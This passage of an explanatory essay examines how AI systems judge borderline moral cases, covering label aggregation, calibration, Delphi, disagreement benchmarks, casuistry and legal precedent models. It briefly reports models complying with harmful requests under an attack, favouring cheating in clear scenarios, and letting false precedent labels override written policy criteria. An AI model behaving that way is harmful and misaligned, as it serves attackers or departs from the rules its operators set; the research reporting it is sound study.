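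Removing unclear cases is sensible in a test of basic moral knowledge, but a good score is then weak evidence of how a model handles the cases that were removed. Hendrycks and colleagues checked this with about 1,000 Reddit posts that had split the voters. They measured how often a model was less certain about a contentious post than about a clear one, where guessing would give 50%. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. The best of them, RoBERTa-large, correctly labelled 90.4% of the ordinary test cases on everyday morality but was not much help in finding the cases that divide people. These models are long out of date, but labelling clear cases and recognising contentious ones are still different skills, and a benchmark of clear cases measures only the first.

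Other datasets include the divided cases and label them with the majority's verdict. With few raters, the label depends partly on who happens to be chosen. Suppose that 55% of a population would call the party wrong, and a developer asks three people at random. The majority will say "wrong" about 57% of the time and "acceptable" about 43% of the time, so two developers who follow the same procedure will record opposite labels nearly half the time. All three raters will agree about 26% of the time (0.55³ + 0.45³), so even a developer who keeps only unanimous cases will sometimes keep the midnight party and record it as clear.

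### What a majority label teaches

Now suppose the developer asks 100 people, 55 of them call the party wrong, and the label is "wrong". During training, the model gives a probability for "wrong", and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, commonly the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. A prediction of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.01, whereas a prediction of 0.55 gives a penalty of 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty, even though the people were almost evenly divided.

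Scoring the same predictions against the actual votes reverses the order. If q is the share of people who said "wrong" and p is the model's prediction, the average loss per vote is:

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

With q = 0.55, a prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 4.61, or about 2.08. Nearly all of this comes from the 45 people whose verdict the model gave a probability of 1%. A prediction of 0.55 has a loss of about 0.69, the lowest possible, because the loss is smallest when p equals q. This remaining loss comes from disagreement among the voters, so further training cannot remove it.

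A soft label is a training label that records the share of people who gave each verdict, so the party's label would be "55% wrong, 45% acceptable". A model that fits soft labels well learns to predict how opinion divides. Soft labels need more raters than majority labels. Even with 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so 55 votes for "wrong" are compatible with an even split in the population. With ten votes, the margin is about 31 points.

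The prediction of 0.99 may be a good estimate of the probability that most of the 100 people said "wrong". It is misleading if read as the share of people who would condemn the party, or as near-certainty that the party really is wrong. A developer therefore has to say what a probability is meant to predict before checking whether it is right.

Calibration is the usual check. A model is calibrated to votes if, across all the cases to which it gives 0.55, about 55% of the votes are for "wrong". A model could be well calibrated to majority labels but badly calibrated to votes. Calibration is also not enough by itself. If half of the cases in a dataset are clearly wrong and half are clearly fine, a model that answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the wrong cases from the fine ones.

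Asking a language model for a score is not a reliable substitute for human votes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models as judges of responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings varied when they judged the same response again, and clustered near the top of the scale. The models rated general quality, not morality, but the result is a reason to check a model's moral score, such as "55 out of 100", against human votes before trusting it.

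### What a 55% share leaves open

A soft label records how the votes split but not why. The neighbours may be torn because "wrong" is vague, or they may hold opposed values. Some may assume that the music was deafening and others that it was barely audible. A few may have clicked without reading. All of these can produce the same 55 votes. Asking the same people again and giving them more facts can help to tell these causes apart.

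| Reason for the split | The same people answer again | Everyone learns more facts |
|---|---|---|
| People are torn over a vague word | Many switch near midnight, few at 8 pm or 3 am | The doubt remains |
| People hold opposed values | Nearly all repeat their verdict | The split remains |
| People assume different facts | Nearly all repeat their verdict | The split narrows or shifts |
| Some people answer carelessly | Some switch at every hour | The switching continues |

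Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a 55% share. If everyone thought the party was wrong, nine in ten people would have to answer at random to bring the share down to 55%. Carelessness matters more for clear cases, because just one person in ten answering at random would reduce unanimous agreement to about 95%, the threshold that ETHICS used for its Reddit posts.

The tests are less decisive than the table suggests. People may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which hides their doubt. Vagueness can also look like a conflict of values. If one neighbour's cut-off falls just before midnight and another's just after, they will disagree about a party that ends at midnight, and both will repeat their verdicts when asked again. To detect this, the developer has to vary the hour as well. These two neighbours will agree about parties that end at 11 pm or 1 am, while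 a neighbour who objects to all parties on religious grounds will still condemn one that ends at 8 pm.

Some of the trouble comes from forcing people to choose. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking raters for a judgement. In a forced choice, the rater picks one answer, while in the alternative she marks every answer she considers reasonable, even if that means both "yes" and "no".

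Two streets of 100 people could each vote 55 to 45 that a neighbour's party was wrong, even though their views differ. On the first street, 30 people consider only "wrong" reasonable, 20 consider only "acceptable" reasonable, and 50 consider both reasonable but split evenly when forced to choose. On the second, 55 consider only "wrong" reasonable and 45 consider only "acceptable" reasonable. If the 50 people who consider both reasonable gave the host the benefit of the doubt and said "wrong" only one time in five, the first street's vote for "wrong" would drop to 40 and its majority label would become "acceptable", although nobody would have changed their view of the party.

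Developers often use language models as automated judges to rate the outputs of other models, for example for toxicity. To choose a judge, they usually merge several human ratings of each item into one "gold label" and pick the model that matches these labels most often. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a judge and a group of people may rate the same answers as reasonable but choose differently when they have to pick one. In an experiment with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of text, the judge chosen in the usual way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

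The analysis separates carelessness and the effects of forced choice from real differences in how people understand the task. It does not show whether those differences come from vagueness, values or assumed facts, so a developer would still need to ask people again or give them more information. Most existing datasets contain only forced choices, which makes even the first separation difficult.

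### Delphi and the verdicts of a crowd

The best-known attempt to train a system on ordinary people's moral verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Anyone could type a situation into its website and receive a short verdict such as "it's rude". According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), people began posting Delphi's answers on social media almost immediately.

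*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the developers' later account of Delphi, which they trained on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated, white Americans. Delphi's predictions matched the recorded labels for 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% to 79.5% for general-purpose models without this training, including GPT-4. The developers say that Delphi describes what people think rather than prescribing what is right. They cite the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases.

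To test fine distinctions, the researchers wrote 259 situations that added details to a simple act, such as "mowing the lawn late at night if your neighbours cannot hear the noise" for "mowing the lawn". When a detail made people judge an act more or less favourably, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the researchers also counted how far it moved. Direction is enough to rank noise at night as worse than noise by day, but to find the borderline hours, a system must also estimate how much worse each hour makes the noise. The examples the researchers print do not vary the time hour by hour.

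Delphi could also class an act as neutral, but that is different from judging it borderline. Tying one's shoelaces, for example, is clearly neutral.

Critics objected that Delphi was less descriptive than its developers claimed, because they had chosen which judgements to include and corrected those they thought biased. A short verdict with no sign of how many people share it also looks like moral advice, whatever its developers intend. Jiang and colleagues concede that complete neutrality may be impossible. They also report that Delphi rejected 1.3% of about 8,000 statements that people of various groups have various human rights. It rejected about 6% of the statements about groups defined by social and economic status, such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have" in the statements, the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%.

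The developers partly blame the gap between how the world is and how people think it ought to be. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a claim about actual societies or about what ought to be true, and the training data does not distinguish the two readings. Here too, a label may not show which question the person was answering.

### How models compare with divided opinion

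More recent work keeps the individual votes. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the second half of 2024 on the kind of Reddit forum that ETHICS used. They had a language model rewrite each post so that it no longer sounded like the forum, and discarded any post whose origin the model could still identify. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma.

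Ten language models then judged the dilemmas, and each answered a dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the share from each model. If 55% of people's verdicts and 89% of a model's were "acceptable", the gap would be 34 percentage points. The average gap was about 25 points for OpenAI's models and 22 for a panel that combined several models.

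The gap between the models' shares of each verdict and the human shares was small when at least 90% of people gave the same verdict, but it rose to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the OpenAI models on the most divided dilemmas. On these dilemmas, even the better models often gave a single verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

Part of this pattern follows from how the study measures the gap. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 5 points when people split 95 to 5, but 45 points when they split 55 to 45. Answering by coin flip would reverse these gaps, and would produce a smaller gap than any model in the study on the most divided dilemmas. The models' larger gap on those dilemmas shows that their answers are too uniform to represent the voters, but not that they understand divided cases less well or take the wrong side.

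The models gave verdicts rather than estimates of how people would vote, so their answers don't show whether they could predict a split. A person who thinks the midnight party is just about acceptable may say so 32 times in a row and still know that half the street disagrees. A model could likewise give the same verdict every time and still predict the split well. To test this, a researcher would have to ask the model what share of people would object and compare its answer with the votes.

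Two features of the data make the gap harder to interpret. People judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten versions, which may have lost details that influenced the vote. The researchers also kept only votes that the post's author was or was not in the wrong. They dropped the forum's other options, including that everyone is at fault, that nobody is, and that there is too little information. These made up only 1.4% of the verdicts, so dropping them hardly changed the totals, but the votes for too little information would have identified some of the people who were unsure about the facts.

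The study also compared the values that people and models mentioned when explaining their verdicts. The models' ten most-cited values accounted for 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) similarly found that most models closely tracked the majority verdict but differed from people in the moral grounds they selected. People in that study agreed with one another at a rate of 0.881. Corrected for chance agreement, this gives a kappa of 0.755, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

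Such differences may not matter at 3 am, when a model that gives most weight to autonomy and a neighbour who cares mainly about sleep can both judge the party wrong. They are more likely to matter at midnight, when the verdict depends on how much weight each consideration gets. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it with a series of closely spaced cases. Russo and colleagues also used models from early 2025 or before, so their exact figures should not be applied to the systems companies now offer.

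Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving a model a different set of values before each answer. They drew each set at random from the values people mention on the topic, so one answer might stress honesty and loyalty and the next might stress compassion. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas.

This is a large improvement, but the second figure is surprisingly good, because even if a model gave 32 independent answers with exactly the right probability, chance alone would leave an average gap of about 7 points near an even split. The divided dilemmas may have had more votes than average, or the method may make the answers less random than independent ones, so other researchers should repeat the result before anyone relies on it. The method also models every split as a conflict of values, so it might reproduce the 55 votes on the midnight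 party even if the neighbours all shared the same values and were each torn.

### Does the verdict survive rewording?

A model that answers "wrong" half the time may be reacting to how the question is phrased rather than recognising a borderline case. Suppose a researcher asks two models about the midnight party in six different wordings. One model says "wrong" in half of its answers to each wording. The other always says "wrong" to three of the wordings and always says "acceptable" to the rest. Both average 50%, but the second model's answer changes only when the wording does.

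In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced MoralChoice, a survey for language models. It has 687 scenarios with one clearly better action, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither action is clearly better. They put each scenario to 28 models in three question styles, with the two actions in both orders, and separately measured how uncertain a model was within each wording and how much its answers changed between wordings.

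Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But in the clear scenarios, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred faking a foul in basketball, and at least seven preferred taking a shortcut in a marathon. In the ambiguous scenarios, several of the most capable models, including GPT-4, had firm preferences, with an average split of about 80 to 20. Four of these models, from three companies, largely agreed with one another. For example, all four chose not to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences led to these answers, but their survey could not test this.

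Most of the ambiguous scenarios are dilemmas between two bad options, and the researchers designed them to be ambiguous rather than measuring whether people disagreed about them. When a system answers one firmly, most people may therefore have a firm view on it too. Some of the clear scenarios may also have been less clear than they looked, because only three people checked each one.

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused the scenarios and found that many models were almost perfect on the clear ones. On the ambiguous ones, their answers became markedly less consistent when the type of question changed. It also scored answers to the ambiguous scenarios by whether they agreed with common sense, and reported that models did poorly. That score is hard to interpret because it requires each scenario to have a right answer, and Scherrer and colleagues had written these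 scenarios so that neither action would be clearly preferable.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (July 2026) suggests that the unstable part is now often whether a model has taken a side at all. The study put dilemmas to models in twelve framings and sorted their replies into those for an action, those against it and those that did not commit. To check the sorting, the researchers compared human classifications with those of two language models. Humans and Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, agreed on 87.9% of 116 replies, and they agreed on the side taken in all 91 replies that both classed as committed. Humans and a GPT model agreed on 78.3% of 120 replies, and they disagreed on the side taken in one of the 83 that both classed as committed.

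Nearly all the disagreement was about whether a reply gave a verdict. This resembles higher-order vagueness, the lack of a sharp line between clear and borderline cases. A reply such as "I would lean towards turning the music down, but it depends on the neighbours" is a borderline case of a verdict. A researcher who reports that a model is undecided in 30% of cases had to decide which replies counted as verdicts, and another careful reader might have reported 20% or 40% from the same replies.

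### Can a benchmark contain the right answers?

Most of these studies treat human verdicts as the standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. Some philosophers think such tests can never show whether a model's decisions are ethical.

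*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) defends that view. A benchmark combines a dataset with a measure of performance, so it needs correct answers to measure against. The paper discusses the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A model that matches the players' choices matches only what those people said they would prefer. That does not show that a car ought to act on those preferences, just as majority support for slavery would not have made slavery right.

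Dilemmas make the problem worse, because philosophers invented them to expose conflicts between theories, not to provide agreed answers. LaCroix and Luccioni add that philosophers dispute whether ethics has objective answers at all. They argue that a benchmark has nothing to measure if there are none, and that even if there are some, a dataset cannot cover the endless variety of situations a system may meet. A mistake may do the most harm in a rare situation. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, since that forces developers to say whose values a system follows.

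The point about opinion polls is correct, and it applies to soft labels as much as to majority labels. A model that perfectly predicts the 55 votes has learned how the neighbours judge the party, but this does not settle whether the party is wrong. On some accounts of vagueness, that question has no answer.

The argument from metaethics is weaker. People who deny that there are objective moral facts still call it wrong to run down a pedestrian for fun, and they can use that judgement as a test. They only have to endorse the standard it applies, not believe that the standard is objective. The argument from rare situations is too broad, because it would count equally against driving tests. No examiner can test a learner on every road, but one who sees her ignore a red light has learned something important.

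Checking whether models agree with people on clear cases is therefore still a useful test, though failure is more informative than success. The models that preferred the marathon shortcut had a defect that anyone could recognise without settling a dispute in metaethics. A model that passes has shown only that it recognises what people widely agree on in cases like those in the test. It might still be unable to apply what it has learned to a case that looks unfamiliar, and its score is not evidence about its judgement of the midnight party.

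Developers also have to check whose clear cases they are using. Hendrycks and colleagues asked Indian annotators to answer the ETHICS questions on everyday morality, which English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain had supplied. The Indian annotators' answers matched 93.9% of the labels. This suggests a large shared core, but the remaining 6% may include cases that both groups find clear and judge in opposite ways.

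A benchmark needs a different kind of answer key for borderline cases. It could reward a model for predicting how people divide, or for identifying a case as close, without rewarding either verdict. The benchmark's makers would still have to decide which cases are borderline, and a split vote would not be enough to identify them.

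## Can a machine judge by comparing cases?

Doctors, lawyers and parents often settle a hard case by recalling a few easier ones that resemble it and asking whether the differences matter. A machine that could do this would not need an exact definition of "wrong", and people could trace each of its verdicts to the cases behind it. Whether the method helps with the midnight party depends on how much we can conclude about one case from the verdict on another.

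### Starting from clear cases

Casuistry is the practice of judging moral cases by comparing them to clear ones. As Luna recounts in *Reflexiones sobre los casos y la casuística en bioética*, people neglected it after Blaise Pascal criticized it in the seventeenth century, until the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in 1988 with *The Abuse of Casuistry*. They argue that moral understanding lies mainly in recognizing paradigm cases, such as typical acts of cruelty or kindness, which even a small child can judge.

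A casuist reasons from the paradigms by changing their circumstances. She might start from the 3 am party, which is wrong because it keeps people awake, and then suppose that it ends earlier or that all the neighbours are guests. After each change, she asks whether the reason for condemning the original party still applies. It doesn't if all the neighbours are guests. Jonsen and Toulmin accept that the method has difficulty when a case fits a paradigm only ambiguously, or when two paradigms suggest opposite verdicts. The midnight party presents both difficulties, since it resembles the 8 pm party about as much as the 3 am one.

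Jonsen and Toulmin's best-known evidence comes from the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which began work in 1974 after scandals over medical experiments. Jonsen was a member and Toulmin advised it. They report that members with very different moral outlooks kept agreeing about particular kinds of research but could not agree on the reasons.

The witnesses were defending a thesis, but if the report is accurate, people can agree on hard practical questions without sharing a theory, as Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements would lead us to expect. The report does not show that comparing cases produced the agreement. The members talked for years and had to issue recommendations, so compromise may explain some of it, and no second commission tried to answer the same questions from principles alone.

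Other accounts give principles a larger role. *Public Moral Discourse*, published by the US National Academies, describes the commission's recommendations as based on the general principles in its Belmont Report. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who defends principles as the starting point of medical ethics, writes that the commission "struggled with principles". He helped draft the Belmont Report, so he is no more neutral than Jonsen and Toulmin. The accounts are compatible if the members agreed on some broad principles and on many cases, but not on how the principles led to the verdicts. But the recommendations covered broad classes of research, so they are weak evidence of whether people would agree about a party that stops at 11.50 and another that stops at 11.55.

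### What a past verdict settles

Researchers in computing and law have worked out more exactly when one case settles another. *Context Graphs for Legal Reasoning and Argumentation* (2020) traces this work to two programs of the late 1980s and early 1990s, HYPO and CATO. Both describe a lawsuit by its factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. In a trade secret dispute, for instance, the defendant has a stronger case if the owner had already told outsiders the secret. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021), one of HYPO's main contributions was a three-step argument in which one side cites a precedent, the other points out a difference or cites its own precedent, and the first side replies.

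*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains the simplest test for whether a precedent settles a new case, the "result model" of the philosopher John Horty. The new case must receive the same verdict as the precedent if every difference between them makes the new case at least as strong for that verdict.

Suppose a weekday party was noisy until midnight and drew one complaint, and the residents judged it wrong. Assume that a later hour, more complaints and work the next day all count towards "wrong", and that nothing else matters.

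| New party | Compared with the precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday, 12.30 am, two complaints | Worse in two ways, better in none | Wrong |
| Weekday, 12.30 am, no complaints | Later, but fewer complaints | Open |
| Saturday, 11.30 pm, one complaint | Earlier, and nobody works tomorrow | Open |
| Saturday, 1.30 am, three complaints | Worse in two ways, better in one | Open |

"Open" means only that the precedent does not decide the case. An open case need not be borderline, since most neighbours would probably condemn the last party without hesitation.

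A few more verdicts settle many more cases. If we consider only parties that end on the hour or half-hour from 8 pm to 3 am, on a weekday or a Saturday, with up to three complaints, there are 15 × 2 × 4 = 120 kinds. The first verdict settles 21 of them. Suppose the residents also accept a Saturday party until 11 pm with one complaint and a weekday party until 10 pm with one complaint, but condemn a Saturday party until 2 am with two. Together, the four verdicts imply that 27 kinds are wrong and 24 are acceptable, and leave 69 open.

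Even if the residents judged all 120 kinds, some cases would remain undecided. If they had accepted a party that ended at 11.30 and condemned an otherwise identical one that ended at midnight, they would still have to decide about one that ended at 11.40. The same is true of many parties with a feature they had never considered, such as a live band. Precedents narrow the range of undecided cases from both sides, but the test can't decide a case that lies between them, so someone has to judge it.

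A judge can settle more by giving a reason along with the verdict. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes Horty's "reason model", in which a precedent records the factors present, the verdict, and the reason for the verdict. The reason consists of some or all of the factors for the winning side, which the judge considers enough to outweigh all the factors for the other side.

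Suppose that the host of the midnight party had warned the neighbours, and the residents condemned it anyway because it was midnight on a weekday. They did not cite the complaint as a reason. On the reason model, a later weekday party at midnight is therefore wrong even if the host gave a warning and nobody complained, whereas the result model leaves that case open. If the later party is also a wedding, the host has a new factor in their favour, and the residents are free to decide either way.

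This depends on how they treat the missing complaint. If "nobody complained" counts as a reason in the host's favour, that reason is also new, so the precedent does not decide the case of the second party. Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, studies the difference between a factor that is merely absent and one whose absence counts for the other side. He also gives simple tests for whether a precedent forces a decision, including for features that come in degrees, such as the hour.

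Precedents can also conflict. If the residents later accept a weekday party until 1 am with two complaints, the precedents imply that a weekday party until 12.30 with two complaints is both wrong and acceptable. *A Modal Logic* makes the same point with lawsuits, and notes that the facts alone then leave the answer uncertain. Courts can often resolve such conflicts by checking which court decided each case and when, but the residents have no higher court whose decisions take priority.

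### Programs that compared moral cases

In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues counted 48 systems designed to take account of ethics that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build. Three of the best-known programs that used cases differed mainly in how much of the judging they left to people.

Truth-Teller, a program Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley developed in the mid-1990s, compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth. A person first encoded each dilemma as a set of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons. The program matched the reasons in the two cases and wrote a short text describing which reasons the cases shared and which made one case stronger. Five professional ethicists graded 20 of these comparisons. On average, they gave them about six out of ten for reasonableness and five for sophistication,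 and gave about eight to two comparisons written by people.

McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, worked on engineering ethics. The professional body for American engineers has a board that publishes opinions on ethical cases, citing the body's code and the board's past decisions. Given a new case encoded as a sequence of events, SIROCCO retrieved past cases and sections of the code that might be relevant. McLaren tested how often it found what the board had cited, and it did better than an ordinary text search. Neither program gave a moral verdict, because McLaren thought that was a human responsibility and limited his programs to finding and comparing material.

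GenEth, by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, went further and learned a principle from cases. For each case, an ethicist rated how far two possible actions satisfied or violated certain duties and said which was better. The program then searched for a rule that fitted all the verdicts. For the party, the rule might be that a neighbour should ask for quiet if this would protect sleep by at least two levels and spoil the host's enjoyment by at most one. The Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%.

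This is a good result for a rule learned from few cases, but it does not test the method on borderline cases. The Andersons wanted to capture principles from cases on which ethicists agree, so a dilemma that divided ethicists was a poor candidate for training. The person who encoded the case had also made some of the moral judgements already. For example, someone who records that a midnight party harms sleep at level two has decided much of what the neighbours were arguing about.

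### Features that change sides

The test for precedents assumes that each feature always counts in the same direction, which moral particularists deny. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, points out that having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. The same feature can even count for an act in one case and against it in another.

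On most nights, noise in the street is worse at midnight than at eleven. On New Year's Eve, many neighbours expect noise at midnight and would mind it less than noise an hour earlier. A machine with the precedent that noise at eleven on New Year's Eve is wrong would apply the usual test and condemn the cheering at midnight because it is later.

A defender of precedents can describe the features more carefully. Perhaps the relevant feature is noise when people are trying to sleep, and the time of night is only a rough sign of that. This handles New Year's Eve well. The particularist will reply that the new feature can also count in favour of an act, since waking a neighbour is good if her kitchen is on fire. The designers can add another exception, but they cannot be sure it is the last, as the park council found with its rule about vehicles.

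In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on simple descriptions in which one person kills another or allows them to die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. He gave it no principles, and it could combine features in ways that a list of separate reasons does not allow. It classified unfamiliar cases reasonably well. Guarini concluded that sorting cases might not require explicit principles, but that revising a verdict was different. People who reconsider a case usually ask which feature made the difference, and that is hard to answer without generalising about the feature.

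The experiment used a small set of artificial cases. The network's success at sorting them does not refute the view that principles explain the verdicts, because the network may have learned something equivalent to a principle. *Moral Artifacts*, a student thesis by You, nevertheless argues that particularism may suit machine ethics better than the common assumption that moral judgement consists of applying principles to cases.

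Precedents are still useful under particularism. Even if every feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, most features seldom change direction, so a system can assume the usual direction until someone points to an unusual circumstance. But this weakens the guarantee that a precedent will bind later cases. It binds a new case only if nothing there reverses the effect of the features the two cases share, and deciding whether anything does is itself a moral judgement.

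### Distance from a paradigm

In *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), the philosopher Martin Peterson, who also defends gradualism, develops a geometric version of casuistry. He treats each case as a point in a space, where similar cases lie close together. Each moral principle has a paradigm case, and a new case falls under the principle whose paradigm is nearest. This divides the space into regions, a pattern called a Voronoi diagram. Unlike the test for precedents, the method gives an answer for almost every case, because two paradigms are rarely tied for nearest.

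Suppose two principles apply to parties, "let people enjoy their homes" and "let people sleep", and only the hour matters. If the paradigms are the 8 pm party and the 3 am party, the border lies halfway between them, at 11.30 pm. That border is sharp, and it is no more believable than one drawn at any other second in the series.

Peterson's grey areas arise when a principle has more than one paradigm. If some residents think that a party until 5 am is just as good a paradigm for the sleep principle, the border between that and 8 pm lies at 12.30 am. Before 11.30, the first principle applies whichever paradigm we use, and after 12.30 the sleep principle does. Between these times there is a case for both, and the midnight party falls in the middle of this grey area. This plausibly explains why the party is hard to judge, but the grey area has exact edges. The method therefore faces the problem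 of higher-order vagueness, because hardly anyone would believe that a party becomes borderline at precisely 11.30.

A more basic objection is that likeness already presupposes moral weights. Add loudness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and place the first paradigm at 8 pm with loudness 2 and the second at 3 am with loudness 8. A new party runs until midnight at loudness 4. With an hour counting as much as a point of loudness, the squared distances are:

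- to the 8 pm paradigm: 4² + 2² = 20
- to the 3 am paradigm: 3² + 4² = 25

The party is nearer the first paradigm, so the host may enjoy his home. If each hour counts as two units, the squared distances become 8² + 2² = 68 and 6² + 4² = 52. The same party is now nearer the second paradigm, so the neighbours' sleep comes first. Someone had to decide how much an hour matters compared with a point of loudness, which is very close to what the neighbours disagree about.

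Peterson can reply that people can judge how similar two cases are without choosing weights, and he has used surveys to estimate distances from such judgements. These distances give a machine a scale that its designers did not invent. But people may call two parties similar partly because they already think both are wrong. The distances would then reflect those verdicts, so the machine could not use them to justify the verdicts to a neighbour who disagreed.

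The objection is weaker against the test for precedents. To conclude that a party that went on later and drew more complaints was wrong too, the residents need to agree that both differences count against it, but not how much each counts. They need weights when one difference favours the host and another favours the neighbours, and the test leaves those cases open. Comparison therefore needs weights in borderline cases, where it is most needed.

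### Stores of cases for language models

Language models don't need each case encoded by hand, a requirement that slowed the early programs. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed building collections of cases that show a model how to respond. They began with 33 requests for legal advice, many from Reddit, and asked 20 legal experts in six workshops which details would change the right response. For a mobile game company that sells user data, one such detail was whether children play the game. The team then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write variations of each request by changing such details, and planned to have members of the public rate possible responses.

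Feng and colleagues warn that ambiguous cases, such as those lacking key details, may not make strong precedents. This is sensible, but a store of precedents that leaves out every doubtful case will be least useful for judging borderline cases. Whether it helps with the midnight party would depend on how closely the clear cases resemble that party.

Supporters see cases as a remedy for vague principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that a model told to be fair infers what "fair" means from its training data in ways that are hard to predict, whereas examples show it how people apply the word. Caputo wrote the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the team behind the case repositories. Examples do add information, but they solve only part of the problem, because a model comparing cases still has to decide which features matter.

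Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions help people and models reproduce a group's judgements. The tasks were to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and to rate the toxicity of posts as two groups of people had rated them. For each new item, a search retrieved the 15 past items with the most similar text. A person or model marked which of these were real precedents, and the final decision followed from the verdicts on those precedents. In the comparison condition, people and models used written guidelines.

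With precedents, people's accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points in four of the five groups, and the models' accuracy rose by 21 to 33 points. The gains were not statistically significant in the fifth group, the forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, which had also supplied scenarios for ETHICS. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum's moderators tolerate ambiguous comments more than the other groups' moderators do.

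In the four groups that improved, the gain depended on making the precedents binding. When people saw the same past cases but could decide freely, they showed no statistically significant improvement over using the guidelines. This suggests that precedents helped by overriding personal judgement rather than improving it. That is useful if the aim is to match a community's habits. But "accuracy" here means agreement with recorded decisions, and the study does not report separate results for items that divided the community.

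Other researchers use cases to train a model instead of storing them for it to search. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to reason about harmful requests, using either long lists of safety rules or short rules with cases. Under one kind of attack, a version of Meta's Llama 3 complied with 44% of harmful requests before training, 38% after training with the long rules, and 30% after training with the short rules and cases. A second model improved much less, from 84% to 80% with the long rules and 79% with the short rules and cases.

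The cases did better in both models, but they came with shorter rules, so the comparison does not isolate their effect. Cases in the prompt alone also made the Llama model more vulnerable (72%) than no safety instructions did, although long rules were worse (78%). The training requests were ones the models should refuse, so the experiment provides little evidence about requests on which reasonable people would disagree.

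### What precedents do to a close call

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied close calls in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They wrote refund and claims requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, and kept 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They showed the model three past cases, each a near-copy of the request with a few details changed, and varied the recorded decisions separately from the facts. The requests concern written policies rather than moral dilemmas, but the set-up resembles a borderline case with precedents on either side.

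One request came from a customer who had bought a game nine days earlier and played it for three hours before an update removed a mode that the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only to customers who have played for less than two hours, and other requests go to discretionary review. When the three past cases were marked "deny", the model refused the refund in all six attempts. When the researchers changed only those marks to "approve", it granted the refund in all six.

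Across the 65 requests, switching the marks raised DeepSeek's approval by about 42 points. The effect was roughly 30 points for two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in the tests run on them. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect on DeepSeek fell to 9 points.

Following the marks is not necessarily a mistake. In one of the past cases for the game, the customer had bought it 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. If the company really had refunded that customer, someone who bought the game nine days ago and played for three hours would have a much stronger claim, and a refund would be correct under the test for precedents. The error would be in the stored verdict. But the researchers had told the model to decide by the written criteria, which the false marks contradicted.

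The facts of the past cases affected the model's decisions in a way that the test does not justify. With the marks removed, the model approved 33% of requests when the past cases deserved approval and 59% when they deserved denial. It may have treated the stronger cases as showing what the new request lacked, or the request may have looked weak beside them. People in the punitive damages experiments also rated mild cases as milder when they could compare them with others. The choice of which cases a machine retrieves can therefore change its verdict, apart from any effect of how those cases were decided.

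Yao and colleagues checked whether this push was a correction. Three people judged 40 of the requests, and the push was about as large for requests they agreed should be approved (25 points) as for those they agreed should be denied (23 points). Both figures have wide uncertainty, but they give no sign that the comparison moved the model towards the human answer.

### A chain of precedents

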